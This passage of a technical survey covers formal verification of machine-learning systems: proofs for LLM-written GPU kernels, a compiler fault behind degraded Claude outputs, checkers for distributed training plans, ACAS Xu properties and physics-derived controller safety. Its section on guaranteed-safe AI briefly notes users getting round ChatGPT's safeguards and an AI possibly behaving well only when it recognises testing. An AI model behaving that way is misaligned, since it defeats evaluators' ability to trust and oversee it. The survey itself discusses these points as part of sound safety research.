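A separate line of work uses VerCors, a deductive verifier for parallel programs. VerCors gives each memory location a total permission of 1. A thread needs the whole permission to write to the location but can read it with any fraction, so no thread can write to it while another reads or writes it. A person normally has to annotate the code with the permissions each thread holds. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) uses language-model agents to write these annotations. On KernelBench's single-operation problems, it proved memory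 safety and race freedom for 74% of the generated kernels, in about three minutes each, but proved that the kernel computed the right function for only 14%.

One kernel that had passed its tests shows why launch sizes belong in the precondition. It computes a sigmoid, with each thread processing four numbers and the first thread of each block handling any leftover numbers. Chatterjee and colleagues report that several blocks can write the same leftover number, and that NVIDIA's race checker missed this race. In the code they print, the race can only happen if blocks have one or two threads, far fewer than usual, so a tester using normal blocks would never see it. A proof that the kernel is race-free will fail unless the precondition excludes such small blocks.

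*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) builds on this approach but uses 32-bit floating-point numbers instead of exact ones. A fixed program translates the PyTorch reference into Lean, and another translates the CUDA kernel into a sequential Lean program. An SMT solver tries to prove the two equal, and an agent takes over if the solver fails. VerCors separately checks the original kernel for races and unsafe memory accesses.

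The team selected 30 KernelBench problems that its translators could handle and gave each model up to five attempts per problem. A problem counts under "both" only if a single kernel passed both checks.

| Problems | GPT-5.6 Terra: Lean | VerCors | Both | Claude Opus 5: Lean | VerCors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 elementwise functions | 6 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 8 matrix multiplications | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
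| 7 multiplications with further steps | 1 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 softmax and norm functions | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| All 30 | 18 | 23 | 11 | 30 | 23 | 22 |

Opus 5 passed the Lean check on every problem, so VerCors was its main obstacle. A safe kernel can still fail VerCors. One matrix multiplication kernel was safe from the start, but VerCors accepted it only after the model stated the array sizes. Each model had only one run, so the difference between them is uncertain.

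Some of the rejected kernels would have been correct over the real numbers. For example, Opus 5 wrote a ReLU step that returns 0 if y < 0 and y otherwise. Floating-point arithmetic has two zeros, +0 and −0, and −0 < 0 is false, so the step returned −0 when y was −0, whereas the reference returns +0. Opus 5 later fixed this.

GPT-5.6 Terra never got its softmax past the Lean check. It computed the maximum with CUDA's `fmaxf`, which ignores a NaN if the other argument is a number, while the reference's maximum returns NaN. The two maxima therefore differ for any row that contains a NaN. With an ordinary exponential, both versions would still output NaN for the whole row, because the NaN also enters the sum. The Lean check couldn't use that fact because it included no information about how the exponential behaves.

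Lean has no exact model of a GPU's exponential, so the translations of the kernel and its PyTorch reference deliberately use the same unspecified function E. A sigmoid kernel that computes 1/(1 + E(−x)) matches a reference with the same formula, whatever E is. The result applies to the real program only if PyTorch and the kernel use exponentials that agree on every input. When GPT-5.6 Terra used a faster approximate exponential in another kernel, Lean treated it as a different function and the proof failed.

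The certificate also depends on the translation from CUDA to sequential code, which nobody has proved correct. The translator assumes that the kernel is race-free, which VerCors has to prove, but no theorem connects the two tools. The SMT solver is in the trusted base as well.

### Choosing between exact and rounded arithmetic

The choice of arithmetic determines which differences from the reference count as errors:

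| Kernel | Equal over real numbers? | Equal in every bit? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU that returns its input unchanged | No | No |
| ReLU that turns −0 into −0 instead of +0 | Yes | No |
| Sum with the additions in another order | Yes | No |
| Variance as mean of squares minus squared mean | Yes | No |
| Online softmax in place of the simple one | Yes | No |

A proof in real arithmetic is too lenient for the variance formula because it would accept a kernel that gives badly wrong answers. For sums, requiring bitwise equality is too strict. Browne and colleagues make the order of the additions part of the specification, so a kernel that divides a long sum among threads, as most fast matrix multiplications do, would generally fail.

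Sometimes the optimised version is better than the reference. For scores of 100 and 99, the online softmax gives about 0.731 and 0.269. The simple reference version computes e^100, which is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, and returns NaN for both. A kernel would also have to return NaN for both to meet a contract that required bitwise equality with the simple version.

A contract could instead limit the rounding error. For a sum of n 32-bit numbers, in any order, the error is at most about n·2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values. For 4,096 numbers between −1 and 1, this bound can be as large as 1, even if the true sum is close to 0. The actual error is usually far smaller. Driscoll and colleagues consider such worst-case bounds too loose to be useful for reordered tensor computations.

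For a kernel with long sums, the most practical choice at present is to prove equivalence over the real numbers and test the rounding separately. The test inputs should include very large and very small values, which exposed the problem in the variance kernel. Elementwise functions have no sums to reorder, so proving bitwise equivalence is realistic for them, and the proof also covers special values such as NaN.

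With either arithmetic, a proof about CUDA source still relies on NVIDIA's whole toolchain. Even a proof about PTX relies on part of it, because an NVIDIA program translates PTX into the machine code that the chip executes.

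## Verifying compilers and parallel execution plans for models

In August 2025, a compiler error made some of Anthropic's Claude models choose words badly. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed new code for picking the next token on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The code used an approximate top-k operation, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but may miss a few. A fault in the XLA compiler sometimes made this operation return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It withdrew the new code from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September.

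Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the history of the approximate top-k fault back to a mismatch in rounding. The models calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but XLA could carry out some steps in 32 bits. In the 16-bit format, 0.400 and 0.401 both round to about 0.4004, so two tokens with those probabilities could tie in one step but not in another. This sometimes caused the most probable token to be dropped. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. The new code fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the top-k fault.

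Tests missed the fault partly because it was intermittent. It depended on which operations ran before and after top-k, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's evaluations also did not detect the drop in quality, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Two other faults were active in the same weeks, and the mixed symptoms pointed to no single cause. One of these faults, a routing error, affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, according to InfoQ (2025).

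Anthropic has since switched to exact top-k, which also has a simpler contract because it doesn't have to specify how many misses are acceptable, as the contract of an approximate operation does.

### How a model becomes running code

A trained model usually goes through five steps, though their order varies:

1. A framework such as PyTorch turns the model's program into a graph. The nodes are operations, and the edges carry tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions.
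2. A compiler replaces parts of the graph with cheaper equivalents.
3. If the model is too big or slow for one chip, a tool divides the tensors among several devices and adds communication between them.
4. The compiler chooses a kernel for each operation, or fuses several operations into one kernel.
5. A backend translates the kernels into machine code.

Errors can enter at every step. Splitting is especially risky because a wrong plan often runs without any error message. Suppose two devices share the dot product of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8):

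```
device 0:    1×5 + 2×6  =  17
device 1:    3×7 + 4×8  =  53
all-reduce:  17 + 53    =  70, sent to both devices
```

An all-reduce adds up the devices' partial results and gives each device the total. If the plan leaves it out, device 0 continues with 17. If the plan includes it twice, both devices continue with 140. Engineers have made both mistakes in real training software. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports 79 bugs of this general kind, found in the records of three training systems. Most came from splitting operations incorrectly, and many of the others came from communication between devices.

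Rearranging data can also produce wrong results without raising an error. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes such a bug in Amazon's software for running language models. In a small version of the bug, two texts, a and b, have three tokens each, stored in the order a1 b1 a2 b2 a3 b3. Cutting this list into two rows of three gives (a1 b1 a2) and (b2 a3 b3), which mixes the texts. The correct method is to cut it into three rows of two and then swap rows and columns. Both results have the same shape, so later operations accept either one.

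### Proving the compiler or checking its output

Engineers can prove a compiler correct once, for every program it accepts, as Nezamabadi and colleagues did for a subset of Dafny. Alternatively, they can use translation validation, in which a separate tool tries to prove, for each compilation, that the output is equivalent to the input. Parthasarathy and colleagues' certificates for Boogie follow the same principle. Both approaches exist for specialised tensor languages. Zulkifli and colleagues cite a verified compiler for a functional tensor language and a translation validator for Halide.

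A verified compiler needs no further checking when someone uses it, but every change to the compiler may require repairs to the proof. This is a serious drawback for machine-learning compilers, which change constantly. A validator can keep working when the compiler changes, because it doesn't depend on how the compiler reached its result. However, it has to run every time, and it may reject a correct program because it can't prove the program correct. A few hours of checking adds little time if a company will run one training plan for weeks.

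### Rewrite rules for tensors of any size

A compiler's individual rewrite rules are easier to prove correct than the whole compiler. XLA's algebraic simplifier contains hundreds of these rules, and its developers rely on unit tests and often restrict a rule to cases they are sure about. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automatically proves such rules correct for tensors with any number of dimensions and any sizes.

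Proofs for a fixed number of dimensions can mislead. One of their examples is a rule with these two sides:

```
left:   keep the first half along each dimension,
        then set to 0 every entry whose indices are all at least 1
right:  keep every second entry along each dimension,
        then set to 0 every entry whose indices are all at least 1
```

Indices start at 0. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the left side keeps (1, 2) and the right side keeps (1, 3), and both become (1, 0). The rule holds for every list. But for a 4 × 4 table containing the numbers 1 to 16 row by row, the results differ:

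```
left:   1  2        right:   1  3
        5  0                 9  0
```

A tool can't check every number of dimensions separately, but for this rule it only needs to check up to two. For the two sides to differ at some position, one index must be at least 1, because both sides keep the same first entry. Another index must be 0, because otherwise both sides contain 0. These conditions involve only two dimensions, so any counterexample in three or more dimensions yields one in two. Arora and colleagues proved that every rule in their language has a limit of this kind, and gave an algorithm to calculate it. TensorRight then uses Z3 to check each number of dimensions up to the limit, with the sizes and contents left as symbols.

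TensorRight could express 121 of 175 XLA rules and proved 115 of them, almost all within a second. The best earlier automatic system could express 18, and only for fixed sizes.

The tool can also help developers generalise a rule. XLA has a rule that moves padding into a convolution, an operation that slides a small filter over its input. The rule excludes most cases with zeros between the input elements, and a comment in the code reads "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved a general version. If the padding spaces the elements two apart and the convolution then doubles all distances, the combined operation must space the elements four apart, and three zeros of padding at the edge become six.

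These proofs cover rules that people re-implemented in TensorRight's language, so XLA's own C++ code could still contain a mistake. They use real numbers, so they can't detect a precision mismatch like Anthropic's. TensorRight also can't express operations that depend on how a tensor is laid out in memory, such as the reshape in Amazon's bug.

### Checking a distributed training plan

Lu and colleagues' tool, TrainVerify, applies translation validation to the splitting step. It takes the single-device model as the specification and tries to prove that the distributed plan computes the same thing. Both are graphs of a full training step, including the backward pass that calculates how to adjust the weights.

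The tool requires a description of how the pieces of each tensor fit together, called lineage, which it gets from the software that made the plan. The lineage may specify that the original tensor is the pieces joined end to end, the sum of the pieces, or any one of several identical copies. In the dot-product example, each input is its two halves joined end to end. The result is the sum 17 + 53 before the all-reduce, and either device's copy afterwards.

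TrainVerify cuts both graphs into stages at tensors with known lineage. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs fit together as described, runs both versions on symbols, and proves that the outputs fit together too. The stages serve the same purpose as the blocks in the AVR proof, and TrainVerify can check many at once. Each stage relies on a result that TrainVerify must prove for an earlier stage, so the plan passes only if every stage does.

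Lu and colleagues recreated 14 known bugs, and TrainVerify caught each within a minute. It also found new bugs in nnScaler, the training framework it works with. In one, the plan divided a text among devices but didn't divide the table of word positions, so the device with the second part of the text numbered its words as if they began the text.

### A faster checker based on rewriting

Zulkifli and colleagues' tool, Scalify, replaces most of the solver's work with rewrite rules. It puts both graphs into an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal, and applies the rules until they produce nothing new. If the two outputs end up in the same group, the graphs are equivalent.

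Other rules track how tensors are divided. Under one rule, if two devices each hold half of both inputs to a dot product, each device's answer is a partial sum. Under another, an all-reduce turns partial sums into complete copies. If the plan lacks the all-reduce, the next operation receives a partial sum where it needs a complete value. No rule covers that case, so Scalify reports the corresponding line of source code.

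The largest models that each tool checked are as follows:

| Tool | Model | Devices in the plan | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | Llama 3, 405 billion weights | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| TrainVerify | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |
| Scalify | Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 32 | 2 min 37 s |
| Scalify | Mixtral 8x22B | 32 | 3 min 1 s |

Scalify ran on a 6-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, while TrainVerify used 32 cores and 1.34 terabytes. The comparison overstates Scalify's advantage, because Scalify checked only graphs for running a model, on far fewer devices, whereas TrainVerify checked whole training steps. Zulkifli and colleagues state that TrainVerify takes days on the 405-billion-weight model, but Lu and colleagues report eight hours. Scalify is probably still much faster on comparable tasks, since its running time hardly changes with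 the number of devices.

It detected 17 of 19 recreated bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's frameworks. The two it missed arose outside the graph. Its main weakness is that it relies on about 6,500 lines of handwritten rules, and a wrong rule could make it accept a wrong plan. TensorRight can't prove many of these rules because they concern reshaping.

Tools such as Aerify and Entangle also rely on rewriting. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares versions of a model written for different frameworks and, during the check, looks for the rewrite rules it needs.

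### Why the checks reach hundreds of billions of weights

Neither tool needs the values of the weights. The split dot product is correct because

```
(w1·x1 + w2·x2) + (w3·x3 + w4·x4)  =  w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + w4·x4
```

for all weights and inputs. If a ReLU follows, both versions apply it to the same number, and the checker doesn't have to know whether that number is positive. A check of what a particular network's output can be would have to consider both cases. A proof of equivalence therefore survives retraining.

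TrainVerify also shrinks the tensors. In a matrix multiplication, every output entry uses the same formula on different inputs, so checking millions of them is repetitive. The tool uses the smallest sizes that still leave something to divide and at least two products to add. Lu and colleagues prove that the result holds at full size if the positions an operation reads change linearly with the output position. This works because two linear functions that agree at 0 and 1 agree everywhere.

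Without this condition, a check on a few entries can miss a fault. For example, a correct program might copy x[i] to y[i] while a faulty one copies x[i²] to y[i]. They agree for i = 0 and i = 1, so a check on two entries would pass, but at i = 2 the faulty program reads x[4] instead of x[2]. For sums, the order and grouping of the terms must also make no difference. "Add the numbers and divide by 2" gives the correct mean of two numbers but not of four, so a checker has to treat the division separately from the sum.

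Most operations in a language model meet these conditions. Three that don't are the masks that hide later words, the table lookup that turns tokens into numbers, and top-k selection. TrainVerify handles them with special rules, which are part of its trusted base.

Scalify saves time by recognising repeated layers. It computes a fingerprint of each layer's original and distributed forms, and reuses an earlier result if the fingerprints match. Llama 3.1's largest version has 126 layers, most of them alike. If layers differ, Scalify checks them separately, which takes longer but doesn't make the result wrong. Reusing a result is only valid if the fingerprint includes everything that affects equivalence. TrainVerify doesn't need this assumption because it checks every layer.

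Both tools ignore the rounding differences that come from adding numbers in a different order. These differences can be visible in training. *AutoParallel* (2026) tested a PyTorch tool that creates distributed plans automatically. Over the last 100 of 1,000 training steps, the loss, a measure of the model's errors, differed from that of an established trainer by an average of 0.80%. Changing only the layout of the established trainer produced a difference of 0.82%. A numerical comparison could easily miss a bug that shifted the loss by half a percent, so an algebraic proof is valuable here, although it does not cover rounding, which needs other tests.

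The graphs must also match what actually runs. TrainVerify gets both of its graphs from nnScaler, so an error in reading the original model could affect both and go unnoticed. Users can also set TrainVerify to ignore deliberate approximations. For example, some DeepSeek-style plans limit which devices may process a token, and TrainVerify can check such a plan as if that limit didn't exist.

Finally, the results of these tools hold only if each kernel does what its node in the graph specifies. Neither tool would have found the fault in approximate top-k, which arose when XLA translated a correct operation into TPU code. Finding it by proof would require a validator for that final translation, with an exact model of the TPU.

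### Small networks in aircraft and microcontrollers

A small network can avoid most of this chain. A code generator can store its weights as constants in a C program and turn each layer into two loops:

```
for each output i:
    s = b[i]
    for each input j:
        s = s + W[i][j]·x[j]
    y[i] = max(0, s)
```

This code is much easier to verify than the AVR multiplication because its loop bounds are fixed and its inner loop needs only the usual invariant for a running total. A proof that treats W and b as parameters also covers retrained weights, but someone still has to check that the generator copied the numbers correctly.

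The contract can require the compiled code's output to match the trained model's bit for bit, or allow a small difference. For an exact match, the C compiler must preserve the order of operations and every rounding step. Many processors can multiply and add in one instruction that rounds only once, which may change the result. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 rounds to 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. The combined instruction keeps the exact product, 1.0201, and returns 0.0001. With a verified compiler such as CompCert, a proof about the C code can also apply to the assembly.

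Aviation authorities care about this match because they normally expect engineers to trace each requirement to lines of code, and nobody can trace a requirement to a single weight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore treats implementing the trained model and verifying the resulting "inference model" as separate tasks. Applicants should show that conversion and optimisation preserved the trained model's established properties, and assess differences between the training and target hardware. An equivalence proof that covers rounding would be strong evidence that those properties were preserved.

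The formal rules are still developing. In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI, with a second planned for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A draft of the industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, was open for comment until mid-September 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, while EUROCAE's page for the working group gave 31 December 2026. The final requirements may differ from the draft, so anyone preparing a certification should confirm which version is in force.

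## Writing a specification for a trained network

The contract for X25519 fits on one lecture slide because mathematicians had defined the multiple of a point long before anyone wrote the assembly. Engineers usually train a network when they have no such definition. They may have thousands of pictures with and without pedestrians, and hope training will find a function that sorts new pictures correctly. The pictures can't serve as a contract because they give the right answer only for the examples in the collection.

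Engineers therefore write properties, which are partial contracts. Whereas the X25519 contract allows only one result for each input, a property such as "the steering angle stays within 30 degrees" allows infinitely many functions, including one that always steers straight ahead.

### Five kinds of property

| Property | Example | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output rule | If an aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, never advise "clear of conflict" | The rule holds for every input in a stated range | Inputs outside the range, and whether following the rule is enough |
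| Local robustness | Changing each pixel slightly does not change this picture's label | No small change to one given input alters the decision | Whether the decision was right, and all inputs further away |
| Monotonicity | A higher drug level never leads to a larger dose | The output moves in the right direction, or not at all | Whether the output has the right size |
| Distance from a reference function | Every score is within 0.3 of the score in a table | The network copies the reference to within the tolerance | Mistakes in the reference, and decisions between close scores |
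| Safety of a physical system | The car never hits the one in front | The outcome itself, for as long as the system runs | Anything that the model of the physical system gets wrong |

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) measure local robustness by δ, the largest change allowed in any input value. They tested five inputs to a network that advises aircraft. For three of the inputs, the network's decision held for changes of up to 0.1, the largest they tried. For another, it held for changes of up to 0.025 but not 0.05.

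This property would be undesirable at every input, because the network would then give the same answer across any continuous range of inputs. Any two inputs in such a range can be linked by a chain of points at most 0.025 apart, and the network's decision could never change from one point to the next. Katz and colleagues also define a global version, which limits how far the output scores may move when the input moves by δ. Checking it requires comparing two copies of the network, which they could do only for small networks.

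A monotonicity specification also compares two copies of the network. It suits inputs with a known direction of effect, such as a drug level. It doesn't suit image pixels, because nobody can say whether brightening one pixel should make the network more likely to report a pedestrian.

A network whose scores are close to those of a reference can still make different decisions. Suppose the lowest score wins and a reference table gives two options 10.0 and 10.4. A network that gives them 10.3 and 10.1 is within 0.3 of both scores but picks the second option instead of the first.

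### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known specification for trained networks comes from ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers described encounters between two aircraft as a mathematical decision problem and computed a score for every possible advisory in every situation. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the resulting lookup table. It has seven inputs:

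- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one 3 degrees per second.

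The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. After the developers thinned it out, it still had 120 million situations and 600 million scores, and took up over 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues estimated that older aircraft computers could hold a version of the table under 120 megabytes, and certifying new computers is slow and expensive. The network they trained to reproduce the scores needed only 2.4 megabytes.

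Close scores were a problem here too. A network trained with an ordinary error measure reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories. Julian and colleagues then penalised errors more heavily if they could change which advisory scored best, and the figure rose to 90–94%.

A later version, which Katz and colleagues verified, has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine vertical times. Each has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and together the networks need less than 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for them. Two of these are, in words:

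- If the intruder is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the aircraft, and both are fast, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".
- If the intruder is behind and flying the same way, the aircraft are 100 seconds from losing vertical separation and the last advisory was "weak left", the network advises "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again.

The first property held for all 42 networks on which it was tested. The proof shows that the networks' advice is sensible for inputs that meet the property's precondition, but not that following it avoids a collision. The speeds in the precondition add up to at least 1,940 feet per second, so the aircraft would meet in less than a second, and a turn of 3 degrees per second would hardly help.

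The second property failed. The verifier found an input for which the network's output did not match the table, and the developers planned to retrain it.

Another failure came from a fault in the specification. Katz and colleagues required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. This requirement failed for 35 of 36 networks because they strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, which the researchers later judged acceptable.

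### What the tables revealed in 2026

With a reference function, engineers can also test the properties themselves. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. They stored the tables' advisories as graphs of yes-or-no questions and merged the repeated parts. A program can check a property on such a graph for every situation in the table.

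They report that several of the ten properties fail on the tables, and they ask whether the tables or the properties should count as the truth. The tables and the properties conflict less than this suggests. Two of the failing properties concern the size or ranking of scores, but the graphs store only the winning advisory. The other two fail only after previous advisories for which Katz and colleagues never proposed them. Every property about the winning advisory holds on the tables for the previous advisories it was proposed for. This includes the "weak left" property that the network violated, so in that case the error was in the network rather than the specification.

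Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92–99% of the situations where the correct entry is "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those that need a turn. An average over all situations would hide this weakness, because most situations need no turn. The networks may have been trained on a different version of the tables, which could explain part of the mismatch. The tables in this test have about 450 million situations, compared with 120 million in the version Julian and colleagues described.

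ACAS Xu was unusually easy to specify. Its inputs are physical quantities, so an expert can describe "straight ahead and approaching" with a few inequalities. It has only five possible outputs. Most importantly, the developers had already computed the function they wanted. They may not even need a network, because the five graphs reproduce every advisory exactly in about 12 megabytes. However, the graphs don't include scores, so they can't handle several intruders at once.

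### Deriving the condition from physics

Katz and colleagues' properties came from experts' ideas of sensible advice. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) instead start with the outcome they want and calculate what the network must do to ensure it.

Their method has three steps:

1. Prove that a set of permitted actions keeps the physical system safe.
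2. Turn this set into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs.
3. Have a network verifier search for an input where the network breaks the condition.

The proof in the first step uses differential dynamic logic, which extends the reasoning behind Hoare triples to programs that include continuous motion. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks the proof. The set of permitted actions, called a control envelope, lets the network select among safe actions, for example to save energy or make the ride comfortable.

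The main example is cruise control. A car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them and v the speed at which the gap is shrinking. The network outputs a new acceleration a at least every T seconds. Negative a means braking, and the strongest braking is B.

At closing speed v, full braking uses up v²/(2B) of the gap before it stops shrinking. The car can therefore still avoid a crash if

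```
p > 0   and   p ≥ v²/(2B)
```

If the car keeps acceleration a for T seconds, the gap becomes p − vT − aT²/2 and the closing speed becomes v + aT. The action is safe if the car could still stop in time afterwards:

```
p − vT − aT²/2  >  (v + aT)²/(2B)
```

Whenever the first formula is true, the network must either satisfy the second or brake fully. Another clause covers cases where the gap stops shrinking before the T seconds are up. Full braking is always allowed because it reduces the gap and the distance needed to stop by the same amount.

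The first formula is a loop invariant because every permitted decision preserves it. The guarantee therefore covers a trip of any length, even though the verifier checks only one decision at a time.

Teuber and colleagues set T to 0.1 and B to 100. Suppose the gap is 5 and the closing speed is 25. The car needs 25²/200 = 3.125 to stop, so it is still safe. If it doesn't brake during the next interval, the gap falls to 2.5 and a crash becomes unavoidable. If it brakes fully, the gap falls to 3 and the closing speed to 15, and the car then needs only 1.125 to stop. The formula requires a braking force of at least about 22. One of the crashes Teuber and colleagues show began when their larger network made a wrong decision at roughly this gap and closing speed.

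That network has four layers of 64 ReLUs, and about 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions. The team trained it further, starting about 13% of the practice runs in the unsafe regions, and repeated this once. The verifier then certified the network for all gaps up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200, except for a small region with gaps below 0.08, where a backup controller can brake instead.

The squares in the formulas make the third step harder, since most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues wrote a tool that also handles polynomial ones.

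They also applied the method to networks for the vertical version of the aircraft system, which tell pilots to climb or descend. Other researchers had already proved a control envelope for this version. Teuber and colleagues considered intruders in level flight and checked the networks for eight previous advisories. Two were safe, but the verifier found thousands of unsafe regions for each of the other six. In one case, the network reversed an earlier advisory to climb into one to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The two safe networks also failed in some cases where the intruder was climbing or descending.

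### Driving, drug doses and gliding

The cruise-control proof assumes that the car in front never brakes. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) removed this assumption for single-lane driving. Their proof lets the other car accelerate or brake at any time, within fixed limits.

The first trained network had 14,917 unsafe regions. It crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs in which the car in front braked hard, although every run started from a position where a crash was avoidable. Such braking was rare in the simulator used for training. When a run-time monitor replaced the network's unsafe actions, there were no crashes.

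The team then trained a second network with frequent emergency braking, and it had no crashes in 1,000 tests. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations started from these regions produced thousands of crashes, so the clean test record was weak evidence of the network's safety.

The project also found disagreements between the simulator and the written specification. In the simulator's original settings, "brake" lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. The team changed the setting before training its networks. It also found simulated crashes that happened even when the car braked as the proof required. These disappeared when the simulator calculated the motion in smaller time steps. The error was in the simulator this time, but an engineer can't assume that in general.

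The same approach works outside transport. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, applied it to a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its level in the blood gets too high. Each dose raises the level to a peak proportional to its size. If c is the current level and k is the peak that one unit of the drug causes, the condition on the network is

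```
c + k × dose  ≤  safe limit
```

With a limit of 20, a current level of 14 and k = 0.01, the dose can be at most 600 units. All earlier doses have peaked by the time of the next one, so their combined level can only fall. A proof by induction in the proof assistant Rocq then covers any number of doses. The condition is linear, so an ordinary network verifier can check it.

This specification also shows how much a correct proof can leave out. A network that never gave any drug would satisfy the specification, which rules out only overdoses. The model treats the body as a single container and assumes that patients swallow the drug, but for severe infections doctors give vancomycin into a vein because the gut hardly absorbs it. The formula for the total level adds up the doses given but omits any drug already in the blood at the start. Rocq accepts the network verifier's result as an axiom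 without checking it.

Sometimes engineers can describe the goal but can't express it in their tools. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) concerns a drone that should follow a target path indefinitely. Of the two available tools, one couldn't handle unlimited time and the other couldn't handle differential equations. The researchers therefore split the goal into two simpler tasks, neither of which covers the whole goal.

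Someone also has to find the control envelope. *CESAR* (2023) shows how to generate one automatically. In its example, a train may always brake but may accelerate only if it is far enough from the end of its permitted track. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses a language model to propose a safe strategy in words, then translates it into formal constraints. This may reduce the work of deriving a condition, but the process still needs a physical model and a definition of safety as inputs.

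### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to far more capable AI, using systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. In the cruise-control example, the world model is the equations of motion and the specification is that the gap stays above zero.

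Dalrymple and colleagues' best argument is that testing can't provide enough confidence for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable AI might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. They compare the situation with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

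Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of AI with general intelligence. They point out that people can benefit from proofs without understanding the AI, by requiring it to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Such a proof concerns the action and its effects, so nobody has to specify what the weights should do.

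Critics reply that this moves the problem into the world model. Biology has no complete set of rules from which to derive the effects of an action, and even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes this point and says that biological specifications would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. It supports verified software but says it is not a substitute for work on AI safety. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says that a proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories.

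Proponents answer that a world model doesn't have to be exact. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest models that deliberately overestimate what could happen, as well as combinations of several models. The highway proof supports them, since it assumes only a limit on how hard the other car can brake and doesn't predict what its driver will do. But somebody has to know a limit that holds. Engineers can measure one for brakes, but there is no obvious equivalent for how a persuasive message might affect its readers. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is hard to define formally, and suggest using several definitions or learning them from data.

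Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make proofs routine, and agents such as Aria can now write them without human help, so the effort that proofs require is a much weaker objection than it was in 2023. Specifications for physical systems have advanced more slowly. The examples from 2025 and 2026 cover one lane of traffic, one drug in a simplified body and one gliding drone, and people still chose the models and the safety limits. The proponents' method already works for narrow machines like these and finds faults that tests miss. The critics have the stronger case about AI that acts freely among people, because nobody has yet produced a world model that covers what such a system could do.

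## Running program verifiers on a trained network

A trained network with frozen weights is a short program with many constants, so the procedure for verifying assembly code applies to it directly and works well when the network is very small.

### A network with two ReLUs

Take a network with inputs a and b that computes

```
y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)
```

As straight-line code, it has five steps:

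```
s := a − b
t := b − a
u := max(0, s)
v := max(0, t)
y := u + v
```

The precondition is that a and b lie between 0 and 1, and the postcondition is that y is at most 1. Working backwards removes y, v, u, t and s in turn and leaves this verification condition:

```
0 ≤ a ≤ 1  and  0 ≤ b ≤ 1   implies   max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a) ≤ 1
```

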